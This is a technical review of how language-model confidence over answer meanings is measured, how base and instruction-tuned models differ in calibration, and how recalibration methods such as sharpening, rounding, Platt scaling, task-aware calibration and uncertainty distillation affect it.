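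Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Multiplying the probability of every string in the top class by 9/14 reduces that class's total from 0.70 to 0.45. The other classes still have 0.30, so rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1 gives the top class 0.45/0.75, or 60%. The relative probabilities of the wordings within the class stay the same. On these questions, the average loss falls by about 0.023 nats.

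The proof looks at how the loss on one question changes with τ. Let R be 1 if the top class is right and 0 otherwise. The change in loss is

log(1 + (e^τ − 1)c) − τR.

At τ = 0, the slope of this expression is c − R, and its average over all questions with confidence c is the confidence minus the accuracy. If confidence and accuracy differ, a small adjustment in the right direction lowers the loss. If they are equal, the average slope is zero, and because the expression is convex in τ, no adjustment can lower the loss.

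Unlike the theorem that full calibration survives merging, this result does not require calibration over strings, and it holds even if the normaliser depends on the question. It also has an approximate version. If adjustments of this kind can lower the average loss by at most G nats, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is at most √(G/2). For example, if they can lower the loss by at most 0.02 nats, the gap is at most 0.1. Kalai and colleagues use the same idea to argue that pretraining should keep their measure of the calibration gap small.

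### Which models should be calibrated?

The theorem does not show that real training produces a model whose loss cannot be lowered in this way. Nakkiran and colleagues need two more steps to get from the theorem to a prediction, and they only partly prove those steps.

They first assume that pretraining already makes every improvement that is easy to learn. If a little more training could teach a model to lower its confidence from 70% to 60% where appropriate, pretraining should already have done so. A 2024 theorem by Błasiok and colleagues gives this assumption some support. It implies that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then the slightly larger network with the lowest training loss can gain almost nothing from them. Real training may not find that network, so this step remains an assumption.

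The same assumption could explain why image classifiers are less reliably calibrated than base language models. Developers of language models watch the loss on new data and stop training before it rises. Developers of classifiers care more about the share of images the classifier gets wrong, and often continue training while the loss rises.

The other step concerns which adjustments are easy to learn. A language model produces one token at a time, so it can change the probability of a class only by changing the probability of each next token. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the required change is

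new probability ∝ old probability × (1 + (e^τ − 1)g),

where g is the probability that the answer will end up in the top class if that token comes next. In the example above, e^τ is 9/14. Suppose Paris is the top class and the first token can be "Paris", "Lyon" or "The". An answer that starts with "Paris" always ends in the top class, so its factor is 0.64. For "Lyon", g is zero and the factor is 1. For "The", which could lead to either city, suppose g is 0.7, which makes the factor 0.75. After rescaling, "Paris" loses a seventh of its probability, "Lyon" gains a third, and "The" stays the same.

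A model that can compute g at every point in its answer needs only a small additional circuit to make the adjustment. This proves that the model could represent the adjustment, but not that training would produce it.

The combined prediction is that a base model will be confidence-calibrated for B if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed over the classes. It doesn't have to predict which class is right. Nakkiran and colleagues call this claim heuristic. The claim is based only on the start of the answer, where prediction is probably hardest, rather than on every point where g matters.

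The prediction also requires the questions to resemble the pretraining data. Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because it does not meet this requirement. To be calibrated on several sets of questions at once, the model must also be able to tell the sets apart.

The argument does not extend to full calibration. An adjustment for confidence calibration is one number for each confidence level, while an adjustment for full calibration can change the weight of every class separately, by amounts that depend on the whole forecast. With 1,000 classes, the latter is a function from distributions over 1,000 classes to 1,000 numbers. There are too many such functions to learn from a realistic amount of data, so it is no longer plausible to assume that pretraining has already found every useful one. Nakkiran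 and colleagues think the argument may extend to some intermediate kinds of calibration.

### Testing base models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these ideas in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, at grade-school level, and OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly at competition level) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA). Each prompt contained five worked examples in one of three styles, so that the models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after reasoning step by step.

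For each question, they sampled 50 answers at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Their normaliser used Qwen3-14B only to extract answers from full sentences and to judge whether answers to factual questions had the same meaning. It used simple text-matching rules for everything else.

They measured calibration with a smoothed version of the expected calibration error, which averages over neighbouring confidences instead of sorting them into bins. With their settings, an error of 0.02 means that the confidences could be calibrated by changing them by at most 0.07 on average.

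Nearly all the base models that answered without reasoning were well-calibrated, on all four data sets. It made little difference whether they answered in a phrase or a sentence, although the sentences could express the same answer in many more ways. The table gives the errors of three Qwen3 models and their instruct versions on the competition-level problems:

| Model and version | Short answer | Sentence | Step-by-step reasoning |
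|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3-4B, instruct | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3-8B, instruct | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruct | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

An error of about 0.95 implies that an instruct model gave nearly the same short answer every time and was nearly always wrong. The handling of the answers may have contributed to errors this large. Some models reasoned at length even when the prompt called for a short answer, so if a short-answer reply to a mathematics problem had more than 15 characters before its first line break, Nakkiran and colleagues discarded it. That rule doesn't affect the errors of about 0.5 for full-sentence answers, which are still about 16 to 29 times as large as those of the base models.

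Larger base models were no better calibrated than smaller ones. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, and accuracy was unrelated to calibration error. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that calibration improves with size, but they measured the probabilities of single tokens.

Nakkiran and colleagues also directly tested whether models are well calibrated when their answers are foreseeable. They used 15 combinations of five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the three answer styles on GSM8K. For each combination, they trained a small adapter, a set of extra weights added to the frozen model, to produce the normalised answer immediately from the question. They trained it on the model's own answers, right or wrong. They then measured the adapter's remaining error on 2,000 new questions as its average loss minus the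 model's semantic entropy, which is the lowest loss any predictor could reach.

The combinations with a large remaining error also had a large calibration error: the five that used step-by-step reasoning, and the one in which the smallest model answered in full sentences. This fits the prediction, but much of the correlation comes from the contrast between reasoning and direct answers. Fifteen points from one model family and one data set can't establish how closely calibration follows predictability apart from that contrast.

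### What post-training changes

Post-training often replaces the log loss with another objective, and the theorem then no longer applies. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model usually gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-Level Reward* that this reward does not depend on confidence, so a confident wrong answer gets the same reward as a hesitant one.

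Suppose that, as far as the model can tell, answer A is right with probability 60% and answer B with probability 40%. If it gives A with probability a, its expected reward is

0.6a + 0.4(1 − a) = 0.4 + 0.2a.

The reward is highest when the model always answers A, so that all its samples agree and its confidence is 100%. The log loss is lowest at a = 0.6, where the confidence is calibrated.

Supervised fine-tuning on example replies still minimises the log loss, so it need not harm calibration in the same way. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example replies, and a version then trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The last step used direct preference optimization, which does not minimise the log loss. The preference-trained version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.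 This comparison separates the effect of the objective from the effect of instruction tuning in general, but only for one base model.

The original abstract attributed the loss of calibration to reinforcement learning, whereas the 2026 conference version by Nakkiran and colleagues refers more broadly to "instruction-tuning procedures". The Mistral result is a reason not to extend this claim to every kind of instruction tuning.

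Other studies of base and instruct models disagree, but they measure confidence differently. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models for their confidence in three ways and found instruct models significantly worse calibrated than base models, whether or not the prompt used a chat format. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) found that instruct models were not generally worse calibrated. It compared eight pairs of base and instruct models on sorting user requests into categories, and the instruct version was worse calibrated in five pairs and better in three. For Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, instruction tuning roughly halved the calibration error. That study used an approximate confidence measure for free text instead of repeated sampling, so it doesn't directly contradict Nakkiran and colleagues.

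More recent commercial models show large errors even under a method close to theirs. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, drew 50 answers per question from five models and had GPT-5.4 group them by meaning. They used separate halves of the samples to choose the top answer and to measure its share, averaging over ten random splits. The table gives their results for SimpleQA and for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions:

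| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA error | Humanity's Last Exam accuracy | Humanity's Last Exam error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.18 | 10.1% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.35 | 20.5% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 0.17 | 15.1% | 0.52 |
| Grok 4.20, non-reasoning | 22.9% | 0.35 | 6.9% | 0.58 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 0.51 | 5.3% | 0.67 |

On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things, the errors ranged from 0.26 to 0.47. Using the same samples to choose the answer and measure its share added at most 0.02, so the upward bias of the top share explains very little of the error. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6's average confidence measured this way was 83.5%, while its accuracy was 48.2%.

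Wang and colleagues did not test base versions of these models, so their results do not show that post-training caused the errors. But hard questions alone do not fully explain the errors, because nearly all the base models in the earlier experiments were well-calibrated on SimpleQA too. Asking the models for their confidence gave a larger error in 12 of 15 comparisons. That comparison is somewhat unfair to stated confidence, because Wang and colleagues recorded a confidence of 100% whenever they could not read the one the model gave.

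Agreement between samples can be a poor guide to correctness on multiple-choice questions as well. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined graduate-level science questions on which at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed. The majority answer was wrong 48% of the time, so treating the level of agreement as confidence overstated accuracy by at least 28 percentage points on average. The figure is uncertain because the data came from students' separate runs, with no record of the exact model versions.

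### Reasoning before answering

Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration to fail when the final answer is hard to foresee. Step-by-step reasoning creates this condition because a base model may need several calculations to reach an answer and can't predict the result before it starts. On both sets of mathematics problems, base models were well-calibrated when they answered directly and miscalibrated when they reasoned step by step.

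The base models that reasoned were underconfident. On GSM8K, the most frequent answer was almost always right, but it made up much less than 100% of the samples. For example, 30 of 50 chains of reasoning might reach the right answer while the other 20 reach various wrong answers. The right answer is then the most frequent, with a confidence of 60%. If this happens on every question, the accuracy is 100% and the confidence is 40 points too low.

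Instruct models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the competition-level problems. On those problems, the three Qwen3 instruct models had much smaller calibration errors with reasoning than without it, although their errors were still larger than those of base models that answered directly. One reason for the improvement may be higher accuracy, since a model that is right 90% of the time can be overconfident by at most 10 points on average. The claim that reasoning breaks calibration therefore fits base models better than instruct models.

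Comparing different models cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because their training differs too. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two post-trained Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning can be turned on or off without changing the weights. He sampled eight answers per question on five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and estimated the probability that two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If n samples are wrong and n(a) of them give the wrong answer a, the estimate is

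sum of n(a)(n(a) − 1) / (n(n − 1)), over all wrong answers a.

Turning on reasoning raised this probability in all ten combinations of model and question set. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger one. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning, so the remaining errors might have come from different questions. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions where a model gave at least two wrong answers both with and without reasoning. The probability still rose in all nine combinations that had enough such questions.

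Althoubi did not measure calibration over answer classes, but the result is relevant. The most common wrong answer's share of all wrong answers is at least as large as the probability that two wrong answers match. With reasoning, the smaller model's most common wrong answer therefore made up at least 51% of its wrong answers on average. When every sample for a question is wrong, that share is the confidence in the most common answer.

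Reasoning could still improve or worsen overall calibration, because it also reduced the number of difficult questions. On average, the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. Reasoning can also reverse how a confidence measure relates to correctness. In the smaller model, answers whose tokens had a higher probability were more likely to be right without reasoning, but less likely to be right with it.

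Semantic entropy fails on errors of this kind too, because it is zero whenever all the samples mean the same thing. Althoubi cites a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues in which semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.88 when the samples disagreed. When all 15 samples gave the same wrong answer, the AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) shows that voting over more samples quickly removes random variation but not systematic error. If the most probable answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes it more likely to win the vote. Samples can agree on a wrong answer, so detecting the error requires checking answers against labelled examples.

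Agreement is still informative in many reasoning models. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) tested nine open models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Nemotron families, with up to 14 billion parameters, on mathematics and general questions. Across 36 combinations of model and data set, answers that the model repeated more often were more likely to be right. This is a general trend, and errors on particular questions can still be large.

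Zollo and colleagues also report that confidence derived from base models was poorly calibrated in their experiments. Methods such as *BaseCal* (2026) use signals from a base model to calibrate its post-trained counterpart. Here the base model provides the confidence for an answer that another model wrote, so the poor results don't contradict the finding that base models are calibrated.

### Changing only the normaliser

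The most direct test of whether calibration depends on B would be to apply several normalisers to the same samples and compare the calibration for each, but no experiment described here does this. In Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, the normaliser changed along with the data set and answer style. Short mathematical answers went through fixed rules, while full-sentence answers to factual questions went through a language model twice. The similar results for phrases and sentences suggest that base models are calibrated under both procedures, but the prompts and answers also differed.

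Zollo and colleagues come closest to such a test. They compared answers to general questions both by mutual entailment and by string matching, and the choice made no significant difference to their results. But they were testing a method that adjusts confidence, using reasoning models that answered in a fixed format, and two rules for matching short answers will often agree anyway.

A proper test could reuse stored samples. Researchers could normalise the 50 answers to each question to an exact date, a year, a decade and a century, applying the same rule to the true answers. They would then measure the calibration error for each version and train an adapter to predict each distribution of normalised answers from the question. If Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation is right, the calibration error should be small wherever the adapter succeeds.

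A base model that reasons before answering may be the most informative case. Before it works through a problem, it may be able to predict whether its final answer will be a whole number, a fraction or an algebraic expression, but not the answer's value. The same samples should then be calibrated for the type of answer but not for its value. If they were miscalibrated for both, the model's inability to predict the value could not fully explain the miscalibration.

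The existing experiments also test only whether the most probable meaning has the right probability. They don't show whether calibration would survive a further merge, such as from cities to countries, because that also depends on the probabilities of the less likely meanings.

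## Can changing the probabilities break or restore calibration?

Software often leaves an answer alone and changes only the number beside it, for example by rounding it, sharpening it or turning it into a word such as "likely". One identity determines whether the new number is calibrated. Let Y be 1 if the reported answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, let C be its confidence, and let h be a fixed function. If C is calibrated, then

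Pr(Y = 1 | h(C)) = E[C | h(C)].

Among all answers with the same new confidence, the share that is correct equals the average of their old confidences. This follows from the tower rule, because a share c of the answers with old confidence c is correct.

The new number is therefore calibrated only if it equals this average. When h is one-to-one, each new number comes from a single old one, so the average is C itself, and h preserves calibration only if h(C) = C for every confidence that occurs. A function that gives several confidences the same new number can change them and still preserve calibration. For example, it can replace every confidence with the overall average, which is calibrated but doesn't help the user tell which answers are more likely to be correct.

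The identity also limits how much calibration error h can introduce. Each new confidence differs from the average of the old confidences mapped to it by at most the average distance h moved them. So if h moves calibrated confidences by 0.02 on average, the resulting calibration error is at most 0.02.

### Sharpening and rounding

Sharpening pushes confidences towards 0 or 1. One common formula is

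h(C) = C² / (C² + (1 − C)²).

Squaring the probabilities of two outcomes and rescaling them to sum to 1 turns 0.8 into 0.64/0.68, or 0.94. If the model was calibrated, the answers it gave 0.8 are still right 80% of the time, so the new number is 14 points too high. The formula leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged and causes the largest error, 15 points, near 0.26 and 0.74.

Setting the temperature to 0.5 has exactly this effect on a forecast over two answers, because a temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T before rescaling. Language models apply the temperature to each token instead of the whole answer, so the effect on long answers is less regular. Lamb and colleagues describe 0.5 as a standard setting in research on semantic confidence. They found that fixed temperatures like this gave systematically miscalibrated confidences over meanings.

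Rounding does much less harm. If software rounds to the nearest ten points, every confidence between 65% and 75% becomes 70%. Their average is also in that range, so the displayed 70% is off by at most five points. It is exactly right if half the confidences were 66% and half were 74%, and four points too low if all were 74%. In general, rounding to the nearest step causes an error of at most half a step, and always rounding up causes an error of less than a full step.

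A small rounding error can matter near certainty. Rounding 99.6% to 100% changes the number by less than half a percentage point, but the rounded figure no longer accounts for the one answer in 250 that is wrong, and the logarithmic loss for that answer becomes infinite.

### What number does "likely" stand for?

Replacing numbers with phrases is a coarse kind of rounding in which the speaker chooses the range of probabilities each phrase covers. Turning "likely" back into a number requires knowing how often that speaker's "likely" statements are true. A dictionary value of 75% is right only for a speaker whose "likely" statements are true 75% of the time.

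In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2025) represent each certainty phrase as a distribution over probabilities. "Maybe", for example, could be a curve centred on 50% that falls off on both sides. A statement with "maybe" then counts partly towards the 40% group and partly towards the 60% group in the comparison of confidence with frequency.

They applied this to 2,662 pairs of radiology reports from a Boston hospital. The chest X-ray report served as the prediction, and the report on a CT scan, which shows more detail, served as the truth. The curves came from a survey of radiologists. Conditions were present more often than the radiologists' low-certainty phrases, such as "possibly", implied, and less often than their high-certainty phrases, such as "likely", implied. The pattern varied by radiologist and by condition.

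A radiologist who writes "likely" gives no number to adjust, so Wang and colleagues recalibrate by replacing some phrases with others. Their method sets how often to replace each phrase with another, to reduce calibration error without greatly changing how often each phrase occurs. For fluid in the lungs, it recommended "may" instead of "present" and "likely".

The same method works on language models. Wang and colleagues had three models from 2024 choose from a fixed list of phrases, and then used each phrase's average as its number:

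| Model | SciQ error before | SciQ error after | TruthfulQA error before | TruthfulQA error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

Exchanging phrases helped wherever the calibration error was large. It did not help GPT-4o and Claude on the science questions in SciQ, where they were already close to calibrated. When the models stated percentages instead of phrases, the errors were higher, ranging from 0.18 to 0.24 on SciQ and from 0.42 to 0.52 on TruthfulQA. Curves that GPT-4o proposed for its own phrases also gave better calibration than curves from a survey of people, which is another sign that the right probability for a phrase depends on the speaker.

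### The function that restores calibration

If the confidences are miscalibrated, some function h always corrects them. It replaces each confidence c with the share of answers at that confidence that are right:

h(c) = Pr(Y = 1 | C = c).

Suppose answers given with 90% confidence and answers given with 70% confidence are both right 60% of the time. A function that replaces each confidence level with its actual accuracy turns both into 60%, and 60% of the combined group is right. Similarly, replacing each whole forecast with the true distribution of answers among the cases that received it makes the forecasts fully calibrated.

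In practice, nobody knows these frequencies, so people estimate h from labelled examples. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve with two parameters. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy in its bin, and isotonic regression fits the best step function that never decreases. The more flexible methods can correct more kinds of error but need more data. With 30 answers in a bin and a true accuracy of 70%, chance alone typically shifts the measured accuracy by about eight percentage points.

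### Why fit the function after normalising?

Adjusting string probabilities before merging them can change which answer wins. Sharpening before the merge, for instance, penalises an answer for having several wordings. In the earlier example, "Paris" has 0.30, "It's Paris" 0.20, "paris" 0.10 and "Lyon" 0.40. If software merges first and then sharpens by squaring and rescaling, Paris rises from 60% to 69%. If it sharpens first, the squares are 0.09, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.16. After rescaling, the three Paris strings add up to only 47%, and the reported answer becomes Lyon at 53%.

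Correcting only the top string's confidence doesn't solve the problem either, because merging can make that confidence wrong again. A safer procedure is to normalise the model's answers and the reference answers with the same function, mark each merged answer right or wrong, and fit h to the merged confidences. This requires no assumption about calibration over strings.

Fitting a function to the merged forecasts restores calibration even when the normaliser depends on the question. In the earlier test where the position of "yes" varied, the forecast for "yes" was always 50%, but "yes" was right 70% of the time. The fitted function would turn (0.5, 0.5) into (0.7, 0.3), which is calibrated across the whole test.

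The fitted function is specific to the normaliser used when fitting it. Years given with 80% confidence and decades given with 80% confidence may be right at different rates, so switching from years to decades requires a new fit. The grader's mistakes also affect the function.

Lamb and colleagues, however, improved calibration by adjusting the probabilities before merging answers. They fitted a single temperature to the token probabilities of three instruct models with seven or eight billion parameters, then sampled answers and grouped them by meaning. The fitted temperature improved calibration over meanings for all seven ways they turned the groups into confidences. It also beat two more flexible methods, one that predicts a separate temperature for each token and one that gives every vocabulary item its own scale and shift.

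Their explanation is that the flexible methods overfit to filler words, which are frequent but carry little meaning, while a single temperature can't. This is good evidence for choosing a simple adjustment if one adjusts token probabilities at all. But the comparison included only token-level methods, so it doesn't show that recalibrating token probabilities works better than recalibrating merged answers.

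### What recalibration cannot restore

A function that takes only the confidence as input treats all answers with the same confidence alike. If it is fitted on an even mix of subjects, it can't correct the model from the first section, which gives 70% on every question but is right on 90% of geography questions and 50% of chemistry questions. Separating the subjects would require a function that also takes the subject as input. Recalibration can't recover a distinction that the normaliser has removed, such as whether a person or an animal is in front of a car.

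The fit also depends on later questions resembling the labelled ones. If users of this model ask only about chemistry, its confidence is 20 points too high despite a perfect fit. Zollo and colleagues measured such effects by calibrating on one set of mathematics problems and testing on another. One version of their method had a low calibration error on familiar data but did worse than unadjusted token probabilities on the new set. They suspect this happened because the relationship between token probabilities and agreement among answers differs between data sets. A version that learned this part of the method from data was more robust.

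Other recent work has helped calibration carry over to new kinds of questions, but has not solved the problem. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models on mathematics to state their confidence before and after reasoning. This improved calibration on unfamiliar questions, but clear errors remained. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trains a companion calibrator and compares it with ordinary recalibration after training. The companion's advantage grew substantially when both methods were applied to factual questions instead of mathematics.

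### If no smooth adjustment helps

One can also test for miscalibration by trying to correct it. If the loss rewards honest probabilities, as squared error does, a forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its confidence lowers its average loss. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues proved an approximate version of this result for yes-or-no outcomes in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023).

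They allow only smooth adjustments, which change C to C + η(C). The amounts added to two confidences may differ by no more than the confidences themselves do. For instance, if the function adds 0.05 at 0.6, it must add between −0.05 and 0.15 at 0.5. Let the gain be the largest reduction in average squared error that such an adjustment can achieve. Let s be the smooth calibration error, defined as the largest average of (Y − C)η(C) over smooth functions η with values between −1 and 1. The theorem is

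s² ≤ gain ≤ 2s.

The proof expands the squared error after the adjustment:

(Y − C − η)² = (Y − C)² − 2(Y − C)η + η².

The average of (Y − C)η is at most s, and η² is never negative, so the reduction is at most 2s. For the lower bound, let η be the function for which the average of (Y − C)η equals s, and add sη to each confidence. The middle term then lowers the average error by 2s² and the last term raises it by at most s², so the reduction is at least s². If the adjustment moves a confidence below 0 or above 1, moving it back to the nearest limit cannot increase the error.

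The earlier example with four city names shows how loose the theorem's limits can be. The forecasts for New York were 0.6 and 0.5, equally often, while the true frequencies were 0.7 and 0.4. Correcting both forecasts fully would lower the squared error by 0.01. A smooth adjustment can move them only to 0.65 and 0.45, which lowers the error by 0.0075. The smooth calibration error is 0.005, so the theorem guarantees only that the gain from smooth adjustment is between 0.000025 and 0.01.

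The theorem is most useful when the gain is tiny. If no smooth adjustment lowers the squared error by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. A similar result holds for the logarithmic loss when the adjustment is applied to the log-odds, log(C/(1 − C)). Then s is at most √(gain/2), which has the same form as the bound for language models in the section on meanings.

The theorem supports the earlier argument that a large, thoroughly trained neural network has little to gain from simple adjustments. Logistic regression can't represent every such adjustment, and Błasiok and colleagues give an example in which it is miscalibrated despite minimising its loss. The documentation of scikit-learn, a popular software library, had described logistic regression as well calibrated by default because it minimises its loss.

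### Calibrating for a task

The methods so far mostly correct one confidence at a time. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) correct the whole merged forecast in *Task-Aware Calibration*. Each task has a normaliser, which might turn "Very harmful, so five" into the rating 5, or a long reply into a decision to call a tool. They call a model task-calibrated if its distribution over the normalised outputs (its pushforward) is fully calibrated.

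Full calibration matters here because many tasks depend on more than the top answer. If a rating's penalty is its distance from the true rating, the best choice may be a middle value rather than the most probable one. For each merged forecast q, the ideal correction gives the true distribution of answers among questions with that forecast. The program then chooses the answer with the lowest expected loss under that distribution. Tomov and colleagues show that, on average, no other rule that uses only q can do better. No other choice has a lower expected loss among questions with the same q, so no other rule has a lower average loss over all forecasts.

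To estimate the correction, they sampled 20 replies per question, normalised them and counted the results. They normalised the true answers in the same way, then fitted a linear function of the logarithms of the forecast probabilities and rescaled its output to sum to one. The function has 30 parameters for five possible ratings and 650 for pairs of such ratings. For each question, they used a function fitted to other questions.

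The table compares the best choice under the original forecast with the best choice under the corrected one, for two of the four instruct models:

| Task | Measure | Gemma 3 12B, before | After | Qwen3-30B-A3B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate a reply's correctness from 0 to 4 (HelpSteer) | Average error | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rate correctness and helpfulness together (HelpSteer) | Sum of both errors | 1.89 | 1.26 | 2.11 | 1.21 |
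| Rate the similarity of two sentences (STSB) | Average error | 1.01 | 0.65 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | Accuracy | 80.1% | 89.7% | 78.5% | 88.3% |
| Call a tool, ask for information or abstain (When2Call) | Accuracy | 68.9% | 74.4% | 74.6% | 78.6% |
| Answer or abstain (SimpleQA Verified) | Score, higher is better | −0.19 | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| Answer or abstain (TriviaQA) | Score, higher is better | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

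On a further task, which asked for every correct answer to a question, the number of wrong inclusions and omissions also fell.

On multiple-choice questions, the correction uses only how the samples were spread over A, B, C and D, so the gain must come from systematic errors in how the models distributed their answers over the letters. For the paired ratings, the models tended to give correctness and helpfulness the same value. The correction weakened this link, bringing it closer to the one in the true ratings. Adjusting a single confidence could not have done this.

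Some of the other gains are less useful than they look. In the tasks where a model can abstain, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses a third of a point and abstaining scores 0, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is at least 25%. On SimpleQA Verified, three of the four models always abstained after the correction. This raised their scores from roughly −0.2 to 0, but only because they no longer answered any questions. Similarly, one corrected model never gave the top rating of 4, because a rating of 3 was closer on average even when the original forecast favoured 4.

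Tomov and colleagues also estimated how much a user loses by acting on the original forecast instead of the corrected one. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, the estimated loss was 8.3 percentage points of accuracy, and recalibration actually gained 9.9. Across models and tasks, the estimated loss was strongly correlated with the gain from recalibration, while the expected calibration error was mostly uncorrelated with that gain. The strong correlation follows partly from the definition of the loss, which is an estimate of what an ideal correction would gain.

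The ordinary calibration error doesn't measure whether correcting a model's probabilities would change its answers. If a model has 90% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time, its error is 0.2, but lowering every confidence to 70% doesn't change any answer. Conversely, a forecaster that always gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) when the true frequencies are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) has no error in its confidence, but correcting its whole forecast changes the reported answer from the first to the second and raises accuracy from 40% to 50%.

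The method needs a fixed list of classes that all questions share, such as ratings or tool decisions. For open-ended questions, Tomov and colleagues reduced the task to choosing between giving the most frequent answer and abstaining. Their guarantee concerns average loss, and correcting the forecasts did not consistently make it easier to identify individual wrong answers.

### Keeping the unmatched probability

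Tomov and colleagues discarded the rare replies that the normaliser could not read. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, keeps a record of them. Before testing, the user declares which phrases express which states, with an extra category for phrases that express none. In Dixon's example, two prompts divide the probability differently between "urgent review" and "immediate escalation", but the total for an urgent patient is 0.60 under both.

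The program then rescales the probabilities of the declared states to sum to one and reports separately how much probability they had in total. That total matters because rescaling magnifies errors. Let e be the combined error from phrases assigned to the wrong state and from miscalculated probabilities, and let m be the smallest total that the user accepts. If e is less than m, the rescaled probabilities are wrong by at most

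2e/m,

summed over the states. One e comes from the probabilities themselves and the other from dividing by a total that may also be wrong. If e is 0.03, the limit is 0.075 when the declared states hold 80% of the probability and 0.30 when they hold 20%. A program can therefore refuse to give a forecast when the total is low.

Rescaled phrase probabilities still need recalibration. Dixon tested this on artificial three-state cases whose correct probabilities were known exactly, fitting the adjustment on 240 cases and testing it on 100 new ones. For two small OpenAI models, the average Jensen–Shannon error was about 0.04. For the model Dixon reports, the correlation between the spread of the phrase probabilities and the true uncertainty rose from about zero before recalibration to 0.74 afterwards.

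Rewording the prompt changed the probabilities less than reordering it did. Paraphrased prompts gave nearly the same probabilities in 94% of cases for one model and in all cases for the other. When the evidence came before the definitions of the states, these figures fell to 71% and 81%. A function fitted under one prompt may therefore not suit another prompt with the same content.

These experiments hardly tested the extra category, because nearly all the probability fell on the few replies the models were permitted to give. The adjustment was also learned from known probabilities. With ordinary questions, we know only which answer was right, so learning the same adjustment takes more data.

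### Teaching the model its recalibrated confidence

Sampling a model many times for every question takes a lot of compute, so Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, did it only while preparing training data. They sampled 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions, normalised them by extracting the chosen option and removing differences in punctuation and capitalisation, and calculated each answer's share of the samples. Isotonic regression on the labelled answers turned the shares into calibrated probabilities. They then grouped these into five equal ranges, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and trained the model to write the matching phrase after its answer. Each range is 20 percentage points wide, so reading a phrase as the middle of its range adds an error of at most ten points.

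Hager and colleagues did not calculate a calibration error, because the phrases have no obvious numerical values. They plotted the accuracy for each phrase, which rose with the stated confidence, and reported the AUROC, which measures ranking. The table compares their method with asking the untrained model for its confidence and with grouping 20 samples by meaning:

| Model and questions | Asking the model | Grouping 20 samples | Uncertainty distillation |
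|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B, MMLU | 0.587 | 0.667 | 0.693 |
| Llama-3B, MMLU | 0.548 | 0.646 | 0.743 |
| Ministral-8B, SocialIQA | 0.539 | 0.603 | 0.632 |
| Llama-3B, SocialIQA | 0.545 | 0.601 | 0.784 |

On SocialIQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations, the untrained Llama model was right 68% of the time when it expressed the lowest confidence and 65% when it expressed the highest. After training, it was right 83% of the time when it expressed high or very high confidence.

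The AUROC for Llama on SocialIQA was 0.784 with the regression step and 0.680 without it. A function that never decreases can't put answers in a better order, so the benefit must have come through the five ranges. Many uncorrected shares probably fell in the same range, while the corrected ones were spread over several.

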